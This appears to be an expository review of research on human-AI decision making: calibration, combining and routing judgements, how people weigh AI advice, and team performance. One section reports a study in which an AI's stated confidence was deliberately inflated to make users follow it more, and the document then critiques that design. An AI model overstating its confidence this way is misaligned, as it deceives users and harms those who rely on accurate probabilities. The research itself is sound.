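The AI is perfectly calibrated, since 80 of the 200 patients it puts at 40% have the disease, as do 120 of the 200 it puts at 60%. The doctor's estimates are informative too: 30% of the patients she rates low have the disease, and 70% of those she rates high. But among the patients she rates low, she should treat those the AI puts at 40% and not those it puts at 60%, because many in the second group only have scars.

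Few doctors would discover this policy. A sensible doctor who would treat a patient at a given pair of estimates would also treat one whose estimates were both at least as high. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez proved that in some situations every policy that follows this rule does worse than the best policy.

An AI's confidence is called *human-aligned* if the true probability of the outcome never falls when either the human's or the AI's confidence rises and the other does not fall. In the table, that probability falls from 35% to 25% as the AI's confidence rises, an alignment error of 10 percentage points. If there are no such errors, some natural policy is optimal. If the errors are small, some natural policy is close to optimal, with a loss at most proportional to their size.

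We can fix this by recalibrating the AI separately at each level of the human's confidence. For patients the doctor rates low, the AI's "40%" becomes 35% and its "60%" becomes 25%. For those she rates high, they become 45% and 95%. She can then treat everyone whose corrected figure is above 30%. Researchers call confidence that is calibrated within many groups at once *multicalibrated*, and Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez proved that multicalibration across the levels of human confidence is enough for alignment. Recalibrating this way requires enough past patients at each level, and the doctor must record her own estimate before she sees the AI's figure.

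They examined existing data from 471 people who judged paintings, sarcasm, photos of cities and strangers' incomes. As the theory assumes, participants became more confident of an outcome when the AI was more confident of it, whatever they had first thought. Alignment was closest for the city photos, the only task on which people with AI advice outperformed the AI alone. But the four tasks differed in many other ways, so this is weak evidence that alignment was the cause.

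*Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2025) describes a later experiment that varied alignment directly. In it, 703 people played a card game. In each round, they saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 and guessed the color of a card drawn at random from the pile. A perfectly calibrated AI then gave its probability that the card was red, and they could change their guess. The researchers varied alignment by controlling which cards people saw.

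When people's first guess was not the best one available, those in the better-aligned groups switched to the best one at least 15 percentage points more often than those in the worst-aligned group. Part of this gap may be due to the different cards the groups saw. A cleaner comparison kept the method of choosing cards the same and recalibrated the AI's figures using the players' confidence. This reduced the largest alignment error from 0.20 to 0.12, but people made the best final guess only about 2 percentage points more often. The evidence for this gain was strong when their first guess had been the best one and weak when it had not.

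### The cost of a joint record

A joint record needs more data than two separate ones because it spreads the same cases over more groups. With 5 levels of human confidence and 10 levels of AI confidence, the separate records require estimating accuracy for 15 groups, while the joint record has 50 groups, one for each pair of levels.

Even 200 cases in one group may not settle who is more accurate. In the shared-hard-cases example, the human is more confident and the AI less confident in 200 cases. The human is right on 130 of them and the AI on 120. Suppose they disagree on 50 of the 200, and the human is right on 30 of those 50. If the two were equally accurate, the human would do at least this well by chance about 10% of the time.

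Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez (2026), in *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment*, calculated what it costs to learn the best decisions by experience. They measured *regret*, which is the total benefit lost compared with someone who knew the best decision for every pair of confidences from the start. For any way of learning, there are situations where regret over *T* decisions grows at least in proportion to

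√(human levels × AI levels × *T*).

The average loss per decision therefore shrinks with experience, but reaching the same average takes about four times as many decisions when there are four times as many pairs.

Alignment makes learning easier. If the AI's confidence is perfectly aligned with the human's, the person needs to learn only one cut-off for each level of their own confidence, such as "when I am doubtful, act if the AI's confidence is above 70%", however many confidence levels the AI has. On data from two human studies, a learner that assumed perfect alignment could do better than one that did not, even when the assumption was somewhat wrong. These results require that the person eventually finds out the outcome, whatever they decided. A doctor who never follows up untreated patients would learn more slowly.

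Coarse confidence levels, which help with any short record, therefore matter even more for a joint one. Two levels each for the human and the AI give only four groups, which was enough to show the problem in the running example.

### What formulas and routers need to know

Formulas and routers lack the same joint information. Nalisnick and colleagues analyzed both, assuming the human and the AI are each calibrated for their own way of grouping cases. They found that a formula can preserve the AI's calibration but generally loses the human's.

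The loss occurs because the formula receives the AI's probabilities but only the human's final answer. Suppose that an AI gives every patient in a clinic a 60% chance of a disease. A doctor can distinguish two equally common types of patient, with chances of 80% and 40%. Following the paper's model of human judgement, she answers "disease" for 80% of the first type and 40% of the second. Among patients for whom she answers "disease", the actual rate is

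(0.8 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.4)/(0.8 + 0.4) = 67%.

The best formula therefore gives 67% to all these patients, which is right on average but 13 points too low for one type and 27 points too high for the other. The doctor could tell the two types apart, but her one-word answer didn't show which type each patient was. Asking her for several independent judgements of each case would recover some of this information, as would using an AI calibrated separately for the types of patient she can distinguish.

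A formula can also count the same evidence twice. One common method updates the AI's probability by treating the human's answer as independent evidence. Suppose an AI has used all the information in a scan and correctly gives an 80% chance of disease. A doctor who has seen only the same scan agrees, and she is right 70% of the time both for patients with the disease and for those without it. The method multiplies the AI's odds of 4 to 1 by 0.7/0.3, which gives a probability of about 90%. The correct probability is still 80%, because the doctor had no additional information. This error is a form of correlation neglect, treating opinions as independent when they share evidence.

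Nalisnick and colleagues tested this method on images that 145 people had classified, varying how well calibrated the AI was. The best-calibrated version of the AI never produced the best combined predictions. They then tested it on skin-lesion images with simulated humans. When the simulated human had only the patient's age and sex and the lesion's location, which the AI lacked, the best-calibrated AI gave the best combined predictions. When the simulated human used the same images as the AI, the worst-calibrated AI gave the most accurate combined predictions. So improving only the AI's calibration can make a team's predictions worse if the formula ignores the evidence that the human and AI share.

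Routers avoid this problem because they use only one party's answer, but they must identify which party is better on each case. The more finely an expert distinguishes between cases, the more finely the router must distinguish them. At the extreme, the router would need so much of the expert's knowledge that it could replace her.

Track records also fall short when the human has private information. Suppose an AI is right on 80% of one kind of case. A doctor is right on 95% of these cases when the patient has told her something important, which happens 40% of the time, and on 60% otherwise. Her average is 74%, so a router without data on when she has this information sends every case to the AI and gets 80% right. With that data, it would get 0.4 × 95% + 0.6 × 80% = 86%. Collecting more data on the AI's inputs would not recover those 6 points, because those inputs don't show when the patient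 has told her something important.

The doctor could tell the router when she has learned something important, if her record shows she can judge this reliably. Nalisnick and colleagues conclude that combining judgements is more natural than routing when the human has a lot of private information.

### Opportunity, risk and the limit on gains

Before building a router, one can calculate the most it could achieve. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) defines two quantities for this. The *opportunity* is the share of cases where the human is right and the AI is wrong, and the *risk* is the share where the human is wrong and the AI is right.

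Perfect selection would use a right answer whenever either party has one. Let *b* be the share of cases where both are right. Then:

- The human's accuracy is *b* + opportunity.
- The AI's accuracy is *b* + risk.
- The accuracy of perfect selection is *b* + opportunity + risk.

Perfect selection beats the better party by exactly the smaller of opportunity and risk, as we can see by subtracting the larger of the first two from the third. Real selection can gain at most this much. If the AI is the better party, the limit is the opportunity, which can't exceed the AI's error rate. So if the AI is right 97% of the time, even a perfect router can add at most 3 percentage points.

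The limit also depends on how often the human and the AI are wrong on the same cases. In the running example, the human is wrong on 29% of cases and the AI on 25%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 0.29 × 0.25 = 7.25% of cases. The opportunity would be 25 − 7.25 = 17.75% and the risk 29 − 7.25 = 21.75%, so perfect selection would reach 92.75% accuracy. If both are wrong on 17% of cases, the opportunity is 8%, the risk is 12%, and perfect selection reaches 83%. Each additional percentage point of shared error reduces both the opportunity and the risk by one point.

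Someone who knew only the two confidences still could not reach the 83%. In the version with shared hard cases, making the best choice for each pair of confidence levels gave 77%. Closing the rest of the gap would require telling apart cases with the same pair of confidence levels, using other information such as the type of question.

A router beats the AI only if it sends the human more opportunity cases than risk cases. If opportunity cases are 8% of all cases and risk cases are 12%, a router that sends the human 60% of the opportunity cases and 30% of the risk cases gains 4.8 points and loses 3.6, a net gain of 1.2. If it sent 40% of the risk cases, it would only match the AI, so the router here must send opportunity cases at more than 1.5 times the rate of risk cases to do better. This is difficult in practice. The routers that Shi and colleagues tested averaged 0.3 points below the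 better party, despite a sizeable opportunity.

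## How people weigh advice from an AI

Most people who ask an AI for advice have neither a router nor a joint record to guide them, so they decide for themselves how far to follow its answer. Psychologists studied how people use advice long before chatbots existed, and found that people usually adjust their own answers too little in response. Some recent experiments with chatbots have found that people adjust too much.

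### Measuring the use of advice

In the standard experiment, called the judge-advisor system, a person (the "judge") first answers a question alone, then sees an advisor's answer, and then gives a final answer. If the answers are numbers, the weight of advice is

(final answer − first answer)/(advice − first answer).

A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means they adopted it completely. *Receiving Other People's Advice* (Yaniv, 2004) gives the example of a person who thinks the Suez Canal opened in 1905 and hears 1830 from an advisor. If they settle on 1885, they have moved 20 of the 75 years between the two answers, a weight of about 0.27. The canal opened in 1869, so their error falls from 36 years to 16. The average of the two answers, 1867.5, would have been off by only a year and a half.

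A weight of 0.27 is typical. It was the mean when Yaniv asked 30 students 15 questions like this one, gave them other students' answers as advice, and paid a bonus for accuracy. Yet the advisors were about as accurate as the participants, and the weights that would have brought the final answers closest to the truth averaged 0.44. Psychologists call this tendency to favor one's own opinion egocentric discounting. *Advice Taking in Decision Making* (Yaniv and Kleinberger, 2000) reported it in earlier experiments, where people gave good advice more weight than poor advice but discounted both.

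Yaniv thinks people discount advice because they know the reasons for their own answer but not the advisor's. This would also explain why the more accurate half of the students gave advice a weight of 0.20 and the less accurate half gave it 0.33, since people who know more can think of more reasons for their own answer. So people have some idea of how much they know, even when they overrate it. A chatbot usually gives reasons with its answer, so if this explanation is right, people should discount its advice less.

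In a second experiment, the more knowledgeable participants gave a weight of 0.33 to advice close to their own answer and 0.17 to advice far from it. Giving distant advice less weight can be sensible, because a very different answer may be a mistake. But it also means knowledgeable people give the least weight to the advice that would change their answers most.

Discounting the advice made these students only slightly less accurate. The advice reduced their average error from 56 years to 45, and adding 0.17 to every weight would have reduced it by only another 3 to 6%. Discounting does more harm when the advisor is much more accurate than the person receiving the advice. Suppose an AI's errors are typically half the size of a person's and independent of them, so that the best weight for its advice is 0.8. A person who gives it 0.27 will have a typical (root-mean-square) error 66% larger than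 the best possible, compared with 10% larger if the two were equally accurate.

*Behavioural responses to advice contexts* defends discounting advice as a habit suited to life outside the laboratory, where trusting others too much can have very bad results. This gives people a reason to be cautious with advisors who might mislead them, but it doesn't help them identify those advisors.

### Averaging or choosing

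The mean weight of 0.27 does not describe what most people do on a single question. Yaniv's students gave the advice a weight of 0.3 or less in 58% of cases, 0.7 or more in 22%, and close to an even split in the remaining 20%. Soll and Larrick (2009) likewise found that people revising an estimate tend either to choose one of the two answers or to average them.

One study compared averaging the judges' answers with picking one judge, using a model that accounted for how likely the person is to pick the better judge, how much the judges differ in accuracy, and how much their information overlaps. Averaging was more effective, which surprised the researchers.

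Averaging does well in the Suez Canal example because the two guesses are on opposite sides of the truth, so their errors largely cancel. If the guesses had been 1905 and 1925, both too late, the average would have been off by 46 years, halfway between their errors of 36 and 56. The average's error is therefore never larger than the expected error from picking one guess at random. Choosing does better only if the person can usually tell whose answer is closer, and miscalibrated people are often bad at this.

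People are more willing to average when neither estimate is their own. In *Judgmental aggregation strategies depend on whether the self is involved* (2011), participants often ignored advice when revising their own estimate, but averaged when combining the estimates of others. They had the same feedback about past accuracy in both situations. It may therefore help to write down one's own estimate and treat it as a colleague's.

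Many questions have no halfway answer. The tenant's lease either allows one month's notice or it doesn't, so she can only keep her own answer or switch to the chatbot's, and adjust her confidence in whichever she chooses.

### Advice from algorithms and chatbots

People may treat a machine's advice differently from a person's, but two well-known sets of experiments seem to disagree about how. Dietvorst and colleagues (2015) let some participants watch a statistical model make forecasts, then asked all participants to stake their pay on either the model's forecasts or a person's. Those who had watched the model were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it do better than the person, a pattern called *algorithm aversion*. Logg and colleagues (2019) gave people the same numerical advice but told some that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from people. Participants gave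 the advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm, which is called *algorithm appreciation*.

Findings of algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation are compatible. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026) summarizes the research as showing aversion after people see an algorithm make errors and appreciation under some other conditions. This fits Yaniv and Kleinberger's finding that human advisors seem to lose a good reputation more easily than they gain one. Neither reaction is a good guide to reliability. An AI that is right 90% of the time has a 65% chance of making at least one error in ten cases, so one error is weak evidence about whether to keep using it.

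Liu and Sinchaisri also had 69 people forecast figures for a city's services. After seeing advice from two AI sources, participants gave their own first estimates only about a third of the weight in their final forecasts. They discounted the advice less than people did in the older experiments, although two advisors would probably have more influence than one.

In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants decided how much to donate after talking to a chatbot, another person or nobody. They rated the chatbots as more rational, trustworthy, convincing and sycophantic than the human advisors, but donations did not differ between the three groups. People can trust an advisor more without following it more, so ratings of trust are weak evidence of influence.

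Chatbots shift opinions on some moral questions. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification (2025)* reports that ChatGPT's advice, with or without an argument, influenced participants' judgements about whether to sacrifice one life to save five. *Tailored to you (2026)* describes a later experiment by Landes and colleagues, which varied the quality of an AI's justifications and found that people seldom adopted badly justified moral advice. People may accept moral advice with no argument more readily than advice with a bad one.

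### How each party's confidence affects the other

People follow advice more when they are less sure of themselves. Mahmood, Lu and Yin model this with a confidence threshold in *Designing Behavior-Aware AI to Improve the Human-AI Team Performance*. A person keeps their own answer if their confidence is above the threshold and takes the AI's answer otherwise.

This habit works fairly well in the running example. Suppose the human keeps their own answer when they say "95%" and takes the AI's answer when they would have said "70%". They get 320 right answers from the first group and 450 from the second, for an accuracy of 77%. Recalibration does better when the two confidences are independent, but in the version with shared hard cases, 77% is the best anyone could get from the two confidences alone.

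Consulting the AI only when confidence is below a fixed threshold fails if overconfidence pushes too many answers above that threshold. If the human said "85%" instead of "70%" but kept a threshold of 80%, they would never use the AI's answers and would be right 71% of the time. Their AUROC would be unchanged, so good discrimination does not prevent this failure.

Mahmood and colleagues propose training AI models to fit the way people use advice. Their method gives more weight to cases where people are unsure, because that is when they will use the advice. In an experiment with real participants, the method made the final decisions more accurate, mostly on those cases.

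*Trust is a two way street* notes that people use an advisor's confidence, along with its expertise, to judge the quality of advice. Relying on confidence is reasonable if confident advice is right more often, but it also gives an overconfident AI too much influence.

People's confidence also drifts toward the AI's, which can worsen their calibration even when the AI is well calibrated. In the income-prediction experiment by Li and colleagues, the AI was nearly perfectly calibrated on average, with a mean confidence of 80.4% and an accuracy of 80%, but participants were right only about 64% of the time. During the stage with the AI, 201 of the 270 participants were overconfident but less confident than the AI, so moving toward its confidence made their calibration worse. The drift improved calibration for only 25 participants, who were overconfident and more confident than the AI.

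The drift also seems to have made confidence less useful for telling good judges from poor ones. Before people worked with the AI, the more accurate participants were slightly more confident (a correlation of 0.17). This relationship had almost disappeared by the second and third stages (correlations of 0.06 and 0.03).

Participants' role made no detectable difference, whether they made the final decision, had a rule choose the more confident answer, or only watched the AI decide. When they made the final decision, their mean confidence in it was about 3 points from the AI's, compared with 8 points for their first answers. So when a person agrees with an AI after seeing its answer, their agreement is not independent support for that answer, and their confidence in it partly comes from the AI's.

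### What users think a model knows

Chatbots usually answer in sentences, so users have to infer how reliable an answer is from the way it is written. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues tested how well people do this in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024). Participants read explanations from three older models (GPT-3.5 and PaLM2 on exam-style questions, and a version of GPT-4o on trivia) and estimated the probability that each answer was right. The researchers compared these estimates with the models' internal confidence, calculated from token probabilities.

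| Model | AUROC of the model's confidence | AUROC of people's estimates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM2 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The models therefore had useful information about which answers were likely to be wrong, but little of it reached users. People's estimates were also less well calibrated than the models' confidence. On the exam-style questions, people overestimated the models' accuracy.

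In a second experiment, the researchers varied the wording and length of the explanations. People trusted an answer less if it began with "I am not sure" than if it began with "I am sure". They also trusted long explanations more than short ones, even though the extra text did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones.

The researchers then looked only at the responses whose wording matched the model's internal confidence. For these, people's estimates were better calibrated and better separated right answers from wrong ones. A chatbot that phrased its answers this way might therefore be easier to judge, as long as its internal confidence was informative.

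However, the matched wording did not make people's own answers to the exam questions more accurate. Participants, few of whom were experts, chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time. Telling non-experts that an answer is doubtful does not give them a better one, so it is mainly useful as a reason to look elsewhere or leave the question open.

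### When the advice is nearly always wrong

People may be less willing to decline to answer a question when an AI offers an answer. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 participants. Each participant got six questions about visual details in films, such as the color of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could decline to answer any of them. The researchers chose details that online text seldom mentions, so that the AI, Step 3.5 Flash, would almost always be wrong.

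In the first experiment, with 314 people, those without the AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, while those who could consult it declined 6%. The AI had failed to respond to about a tenth of the requests, so the researchers repeated the experiment with 310 people, using prerecorded wrong answers. This time, people without the AI declined 44% of the questions, and those who could consult it declined 3%.

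The other three experiments also varied whether accuracy affected participants' pay. Half of the participants gained 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and got nothing for declining to answer. Study 2 had 812 participants. Study 3 had 843 and showed a reminder of the payments beside every question. Study 4 had 853 and showed the AI's answer automatically.

| Study | Paid for accuracy | Declined without AI | Declined with AI | Right without AI | Right with AI |
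|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2 | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3 | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3 | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4 | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4 | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

People with the AI answered more questions but got fewer right. Across the groups that weren't paid for accuracy, those with the AI got 9.2% of the questions right, compared with 27.5% for those without it. Some participants must therefore have given up correct answers that they knew or could have worked out.

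Study 2 also measured confidence on a scale from 0 to 100. Among people who were not paid for accuracy, mean confidence was 30 for those without the AI and 76 for those with it. If we read these ratings as percentages, access to the AI raised overconfidence from about 2 points to 66.

Paying participants for accuracy made them more careful with the AI. Those who could request advice did so 4.9 times out of six instead of 5.4 in Study 2, and 4.5 instead of 5.3 in Study 3. Their accuracy rose in all three studies. The payments also made people with the AI decline more often in Studies 3 and 4, but still far less often than people without it. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that access to the AI would weaken the effect of payments on declining, but they found no evidence that it did.

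Under these payments, answering earns money on average only if a person is more than 50% likely to be right. In Study 3, people with the AI were right on 16% of the questions and wrong on 76%, so they lost an average of 6 cents per question. Those without it lost about half a cent per question, so both groups would have done better by declining every question.

Wrong advice is useful in research because, when the advice is almost always wrong, any loss of accuracy shows that people failed to notice a problem with it. If an AI is usually right, following it may be sensible, so an experimenter cannot easily tell good judgement from blind trust.

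But this design cannot show how often people are misled in ordinary use, or that the participants were irrational to follow the advice. Someone who expects to get 30% of the questions right alone, and knows from experience that chatbots are right about 75% of the time, should follow the chatbot and could reasonably be 76% confident in the answer. The participants got no feedback, and the researchers chose questions that would mislead the AI, much as quiz writers choose questions that mislead people. Stronger models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, often answered all but the hardest question correctly.

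The experiments also do not show whether people would decline as rarely when the AI is usually right. If people did, that could be an improvement, since declining is a mistake when a reliable answer is available.

Marcoccia and colleagues contrast their results with the older finding that people move only about a third of the way toward advice. The comparison is loose because their participants did not record an answer before seeing the AI's, so nobody can calculate their weight of advice. Yaniv et al. (2012) link discounting advice to already having an opinion. A person who asks the AI first may have no opinion to defend, so they may accept an answer they would otherwise have questioned.

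### Can two biases cancel?

If people give too little weight to good advice, an AI that overstates its confidence might push them closer to the right weight. For instance, suppose in the running example that the human always follows whichever answer has the higher stated confidence, and that the two confidences are independent. With the AI's inflated confidences of 99% and 90%, the human-AI pair is right 79% of the time.

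Recalibrating only the AI can make the pair less accurate if the human remains overconfident. Suppose the developer recalibrates the AI so that it states 90% and 60%. The human's "95%" answers, which are right 80% of the time, now override the AI's accurate "90%" answers, and the pair loses 20 right answers. It gains 15 where the human's "70%" answers now override the AI's "60%" answers. Overall accuracy falls slightly, to 78.5%. In the version with shared hard cases, it falls from 76% to 74%.

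Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou, in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, tested the idea with people in 2022. Participants answered yes/no questions about the period of a painting, the city in a photo, sarcasm in online comments or a person's income. They marked their answer and confidence on a sliding scale, saw the advice, and could then move the marker. They knew that the advice was about 80% accurate. (The "AI" was really the average of earlier participants' answers, which was roughly calibrated.)

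In the first set of data, people moved the marker only about half the time. The researchers used these data to train a two-stage model of human behavior, which predicted whether a person would respond to the advice and, if so, how far they would move the marker. They then searched for the change to the AI's stated confidence that, according to the model, would lead to the best final answers. This change raised the confidence of all the advice and set a minimum, so even weak advice looked fairly confident. It never altered which answer the AI recommended.

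They then randomly assigned new participants, 50 per task, to see either the AI's original confidence or the exaggerated version. Exaggeration improved final accuracy on nearly all the tasks, by about 2 to 6% according to Stanford HAI's *"Worse" AI Counterintuitively Enhances Human Decision Making and Performance* (2022). Among additional participants in the UK, accuracy rose by 8.5 percentage points on the paintings and 1.7 on the city photos.

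Exaggerating the AI's confidence helped because people often ignored advice given with only moderate confidence. They changed their answers far more often when the AI's confidence was between 80 and 90% than when it was between 60 and 70%. The advice was usually better than their own first answers, so paying more attention to it helped more often than it hurt. Exaggeration also raised the confidence of wrong advice, so the benefit depends on the AI being more accurate than the person. In simulations, the gain was 3.1 percentage points when the advice was 85% accurate and only 0.7 when it was 75% accurate.

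This early result comes from narrow conditions. None of the participants were experts, the advice was generally more accurate than their own answers, and they never learned which answers were right. Vodrahalli and colleagues write that their methods are not currently suitable for practical use.

In *How Displaying AI Confidence Affects Reliance and Hybrid Human-AI Performance*, Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers had 135 people identify objects in noisy images with help from one of three AI classifiers. Some participants saw only the AI's answer, while others also saw its confidence. With the best classifier, seeing the confidence raised the odds of a correct final answer by 14%. With the worst, which was less accurate than people, it lowered those odds by 23% and made people more likely to change their answers. The worst classifier was also the most poorly calibrated, although the researchers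 had not deliberately exaggerated its confidence. Its inaccuracy and its misleading confidence may each have contributed to the harm.

The benefit may also fade with use. *Learning to Trust* found that people who get feedback can learn to discount an AI's inflated figures. Without feedback, people's own confidence may rise toward the AI's, which would reduce the advantage of its exaggerated advice over their first answers. Li and colleagues suggest nearly the opposite design, pairing overconfident people with a less confident AI to lower their confidence. That might improve their calibration, but it could also make them ignore more good advice.

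### The objection that exaggeration misleads

An AI that says 90% when it has good reason to say 75% gives its user false information. Vodrahalli and colleagues agree that their AI can mislead people, and say they wanted to draw attention to human behavior, not to recommend the method. Zou, one of the three, told Stanford HAI that some people will inevitably make mistakes with any AI, because a fallible human makes the final decision. Even well-calibrated advice can't prevent those mistakes if people ignore it.

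This reply considers only how many answers users get right. A user may need the probability itself. For example, a doctor may have a dangerous treatment that is worth giving only when the disease is more than 95% probable. If the system shows her 97% for a diagnosis that is 85% likely to be right, she will give the treatment when she should not. Exaggerating confidence to help the average user also harms users who already give the advice the right weight. Users who discover the exaggeration may stop trusting even the system's accurate figures.

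In the running example, correcting the human's confidence achieves more without misleading anyone. Recalibrating only the AI gives 78.5%, while recalibrating the human as well gives 80.5% if the two confidences are independent. A system could do this openly by telling the user, "When you have said 95% in the past, you were right 80% of the time."

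## Whether human-AI teams beat their better member

People can use an AI's advice badly and still do better with it than without it. In published experiments, human-AI teams have on average outperformed the human alone but done worse than the better of the human and the AI working separately.

### A meta-analysis of 106 experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. It included only experiments that measured the performance of the human alone, the AI alone and the two together. The tasks included classifying images, predicting house prices and writing code. Many experiments tested several conditions or recorded several scores, which gave 370 results in all.

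The experiments used different scales, so Vaccaro and colleagues converted each result to Hedges' *g*, which expresses the difference between two averages relative to how much individuals vary:

*g* = *J* × (team's average − comparison average)/*s*.

Here *s* is the standard deviation of individual scores, and *J* is a correction for small samples, about 0.98 for two groups of 20 people. If teams average 75%, the better party averages 78%, and *s* is 10 points, then *g* is about −0.3. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

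| Comparison | Results | Average *g* | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team against human alone | 370 | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Team against the better party | 370 | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, where the human was better alone | 121 | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.65 |
| The same, where the AI was better alone | 249 | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

On average, then, there was augmentation but not complementarity. The 0.64 may be too high, because statistical tests suggested that experiments were more likely to be published if the AI had helped people. The same tests found no such bias in the comparison with the better party, but that comparison tends to overstate the team's loss slightly. When the human and the AI perform about equally well, chance helps determine which one scores higher, so the better party's score tends to be a little too high.

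Results varied widely around these averages. The team beat the better party in 140 of the 315 results on decision tasks scored by accuracy. Teams also did better when people had to create something, such as a text or an image (average *g* against the better party = 0.19), than when they chose among options or gave a number (*g* = −0.27). This difference was statistically significant, but only 34 results came from creation tasks, and their average gain could be due to chance.

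### Why it matters who is better alone

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are more accurate than an AI are also better at judging when to trust themselves. They illustrate this with two tasks from *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, Perer and Hong, 2023). The AI was equally accurate on both tasks, and the participants came from the same pool.

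| Task | AI alone | Human alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Classifying images of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

These figures fit the explanation. Suppose that participants were right whenever both they and the AI would have been right alone, and wrong whenever both would have been wrong. If their errors were independent of the AI's, then in the cases where exactly one of the two would have been right alone, participants chose the right answer about 86% of the time for the birds and 60% for the reviews. Always following the AI on the reviews would have been right in 69% of those cases. A different overlap in errors would change these numbers but not their order, since the bird figure must be at least 78% and the review figure at most 78%.

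However, the split in the meta-analysis could also arise if everyone were equally good at judging when to trust themselves. Suppose people switch to the AI's answer in 60% of cases where only the AI is right and 20% of cases where only they are right. If their errors are independent of the AI's, a person who is right 81% of the time alone would reach 85% with the AI, which is right 73% of the time, and so beat both. A person who is right 55% of the time would improve much more, to 72%, but still fall short of the AI.

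A person with the last word starts from their own answer, so they do better than they would alone if switching to the AI's answer gains them more right answers than it loses. To beat a more accurate AI, that net gain must also exceed the AI's lead in accuracy. The two tasks show that people's ability to choose between the answers can vary, but they are only two examples, and people may simply find it easier to notice a misidentified bird than a wrong verdict on a review.

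Cabrera and colleagues tested 225 people on three tasks and showed some of them descriptions of how accurate the AI was on particular kinds of case. They found that such descriptions can improve the final answers. The descriptions helped people notice the AI's failures and rely on it more where it was more accurate. They give people some of the information that a joint record would contain.

### Older AI and human final decisions

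Most of the AI systems in the meta-analysis were weaker than today's. About 107 of the 370 results involved simple statistical models, and in another 65 the researchers simulated the AI. The other 198 involved deep learning, but the search for papers ended months after the release of GPT-4. The average *g* against the better party rose from −0.56 for papers published in 2020 to 0.11 for those from 2023, though the 2023 figure is not reliably different from zero. Vaccaro and colleagues think researchers may have become better at designing experiments in which the two parties complement each other.

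In more than 95% of the systems, the human made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. The average loss is therefore evidence about AI assistance and does not show that routers or formulas would also fail. Only three experiments divided the work between the human and the AI in advance. In one of them, physical therapists corrected an AI's analysis of particular features of a patient, and the AI then produced the overall assessment. These assessments were 93% accurate, compared with 75% for the therapists alone and 87% for the AI alone.

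Showing an AI's confidence and explaining its output are two popular ways to help people use it, but neither made a detectable difference on average. People may need to learn from experience how much to rely on an AI's confidence and explanations, and they had little chance to do so in most of the experiments.

### Feedback on outcomes

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, reanalyzed the same 74 papers. In a typical experiment, people worked through about 30 cases in one session, without practice or ever learning the right answers. Only 10 of the papers included conditions with feedback on outcomes. The table shows the average *g* for the team against its better member.

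| Condition | Average *g* | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback | 0.12 | −0.28 to 0.34 |
| No feedback | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 |
| AI explanations and feedback | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |
| AI explanations, no feedback | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |

An explanation can make a wrong answer more convincing, but with feedback, people can learn which explanations tend to accompany right answers. In three studies with data on each case, Berger and colleagues found that participants came to side more with an AI that outperformed them, but only when they had informative signals to learn from.

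The evidence that feedback produces complementarity is weak. The figure for explanations with feedback comes from 24 results, and its interval includes zero. None of the studies randomly assigned participants to receive feedback, so those who got it may have done better for other reasons, such as easier tasks. The pattern held when Berger and colleagues controlled for other features of the studies one at a time, but they call their reanalysis "by no means definitive". There is better evidence for the loss when people got explanations without feedback, which is how people usually get advice from a chatbot.

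### Radiologists with AI predictions

Most participants in the meta-analysis were not experts. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) tested 227 professional radiologists on chest X-rays from 324 past patients. The radiologists judged cases with and without an AI's predictions, and with and without the patient's clinical history, which included the treating doctor's notes and laboratory results. The AI used only the X-ray. The standard for a correct diagnosis was the average opinion of five experienced chest specialists.

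The AI had an AUROC of 0.85, better than 78% of the radiologists. (Here the AUROC measures how well predictions separate patients with a condition from those without it, not right answers from wrong ones.) Statistically combining the radiologists' judgements with the AI's raised this to 0.88, so the radiologists had useful information that the AI lacked. Showing them the AI's predictions did not make them more accurate on average, but showing them the clinical history reduced their average distance from the specialists' verdict by 4%.

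The radiologists moved their estimates about 18% closer to the AI's after seeing its predictions. This helped when the AI was confident that a condition was absent, but did about as much harm when the AI was uncertain.

To find out why, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a model of how the radiologists revised their estimates. It uses log-odds, the logarithm of the probability that a condition is present divided by the probability that it is absent:

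new log-odds = *b* × AI's evidence + *d* × own log-odds.

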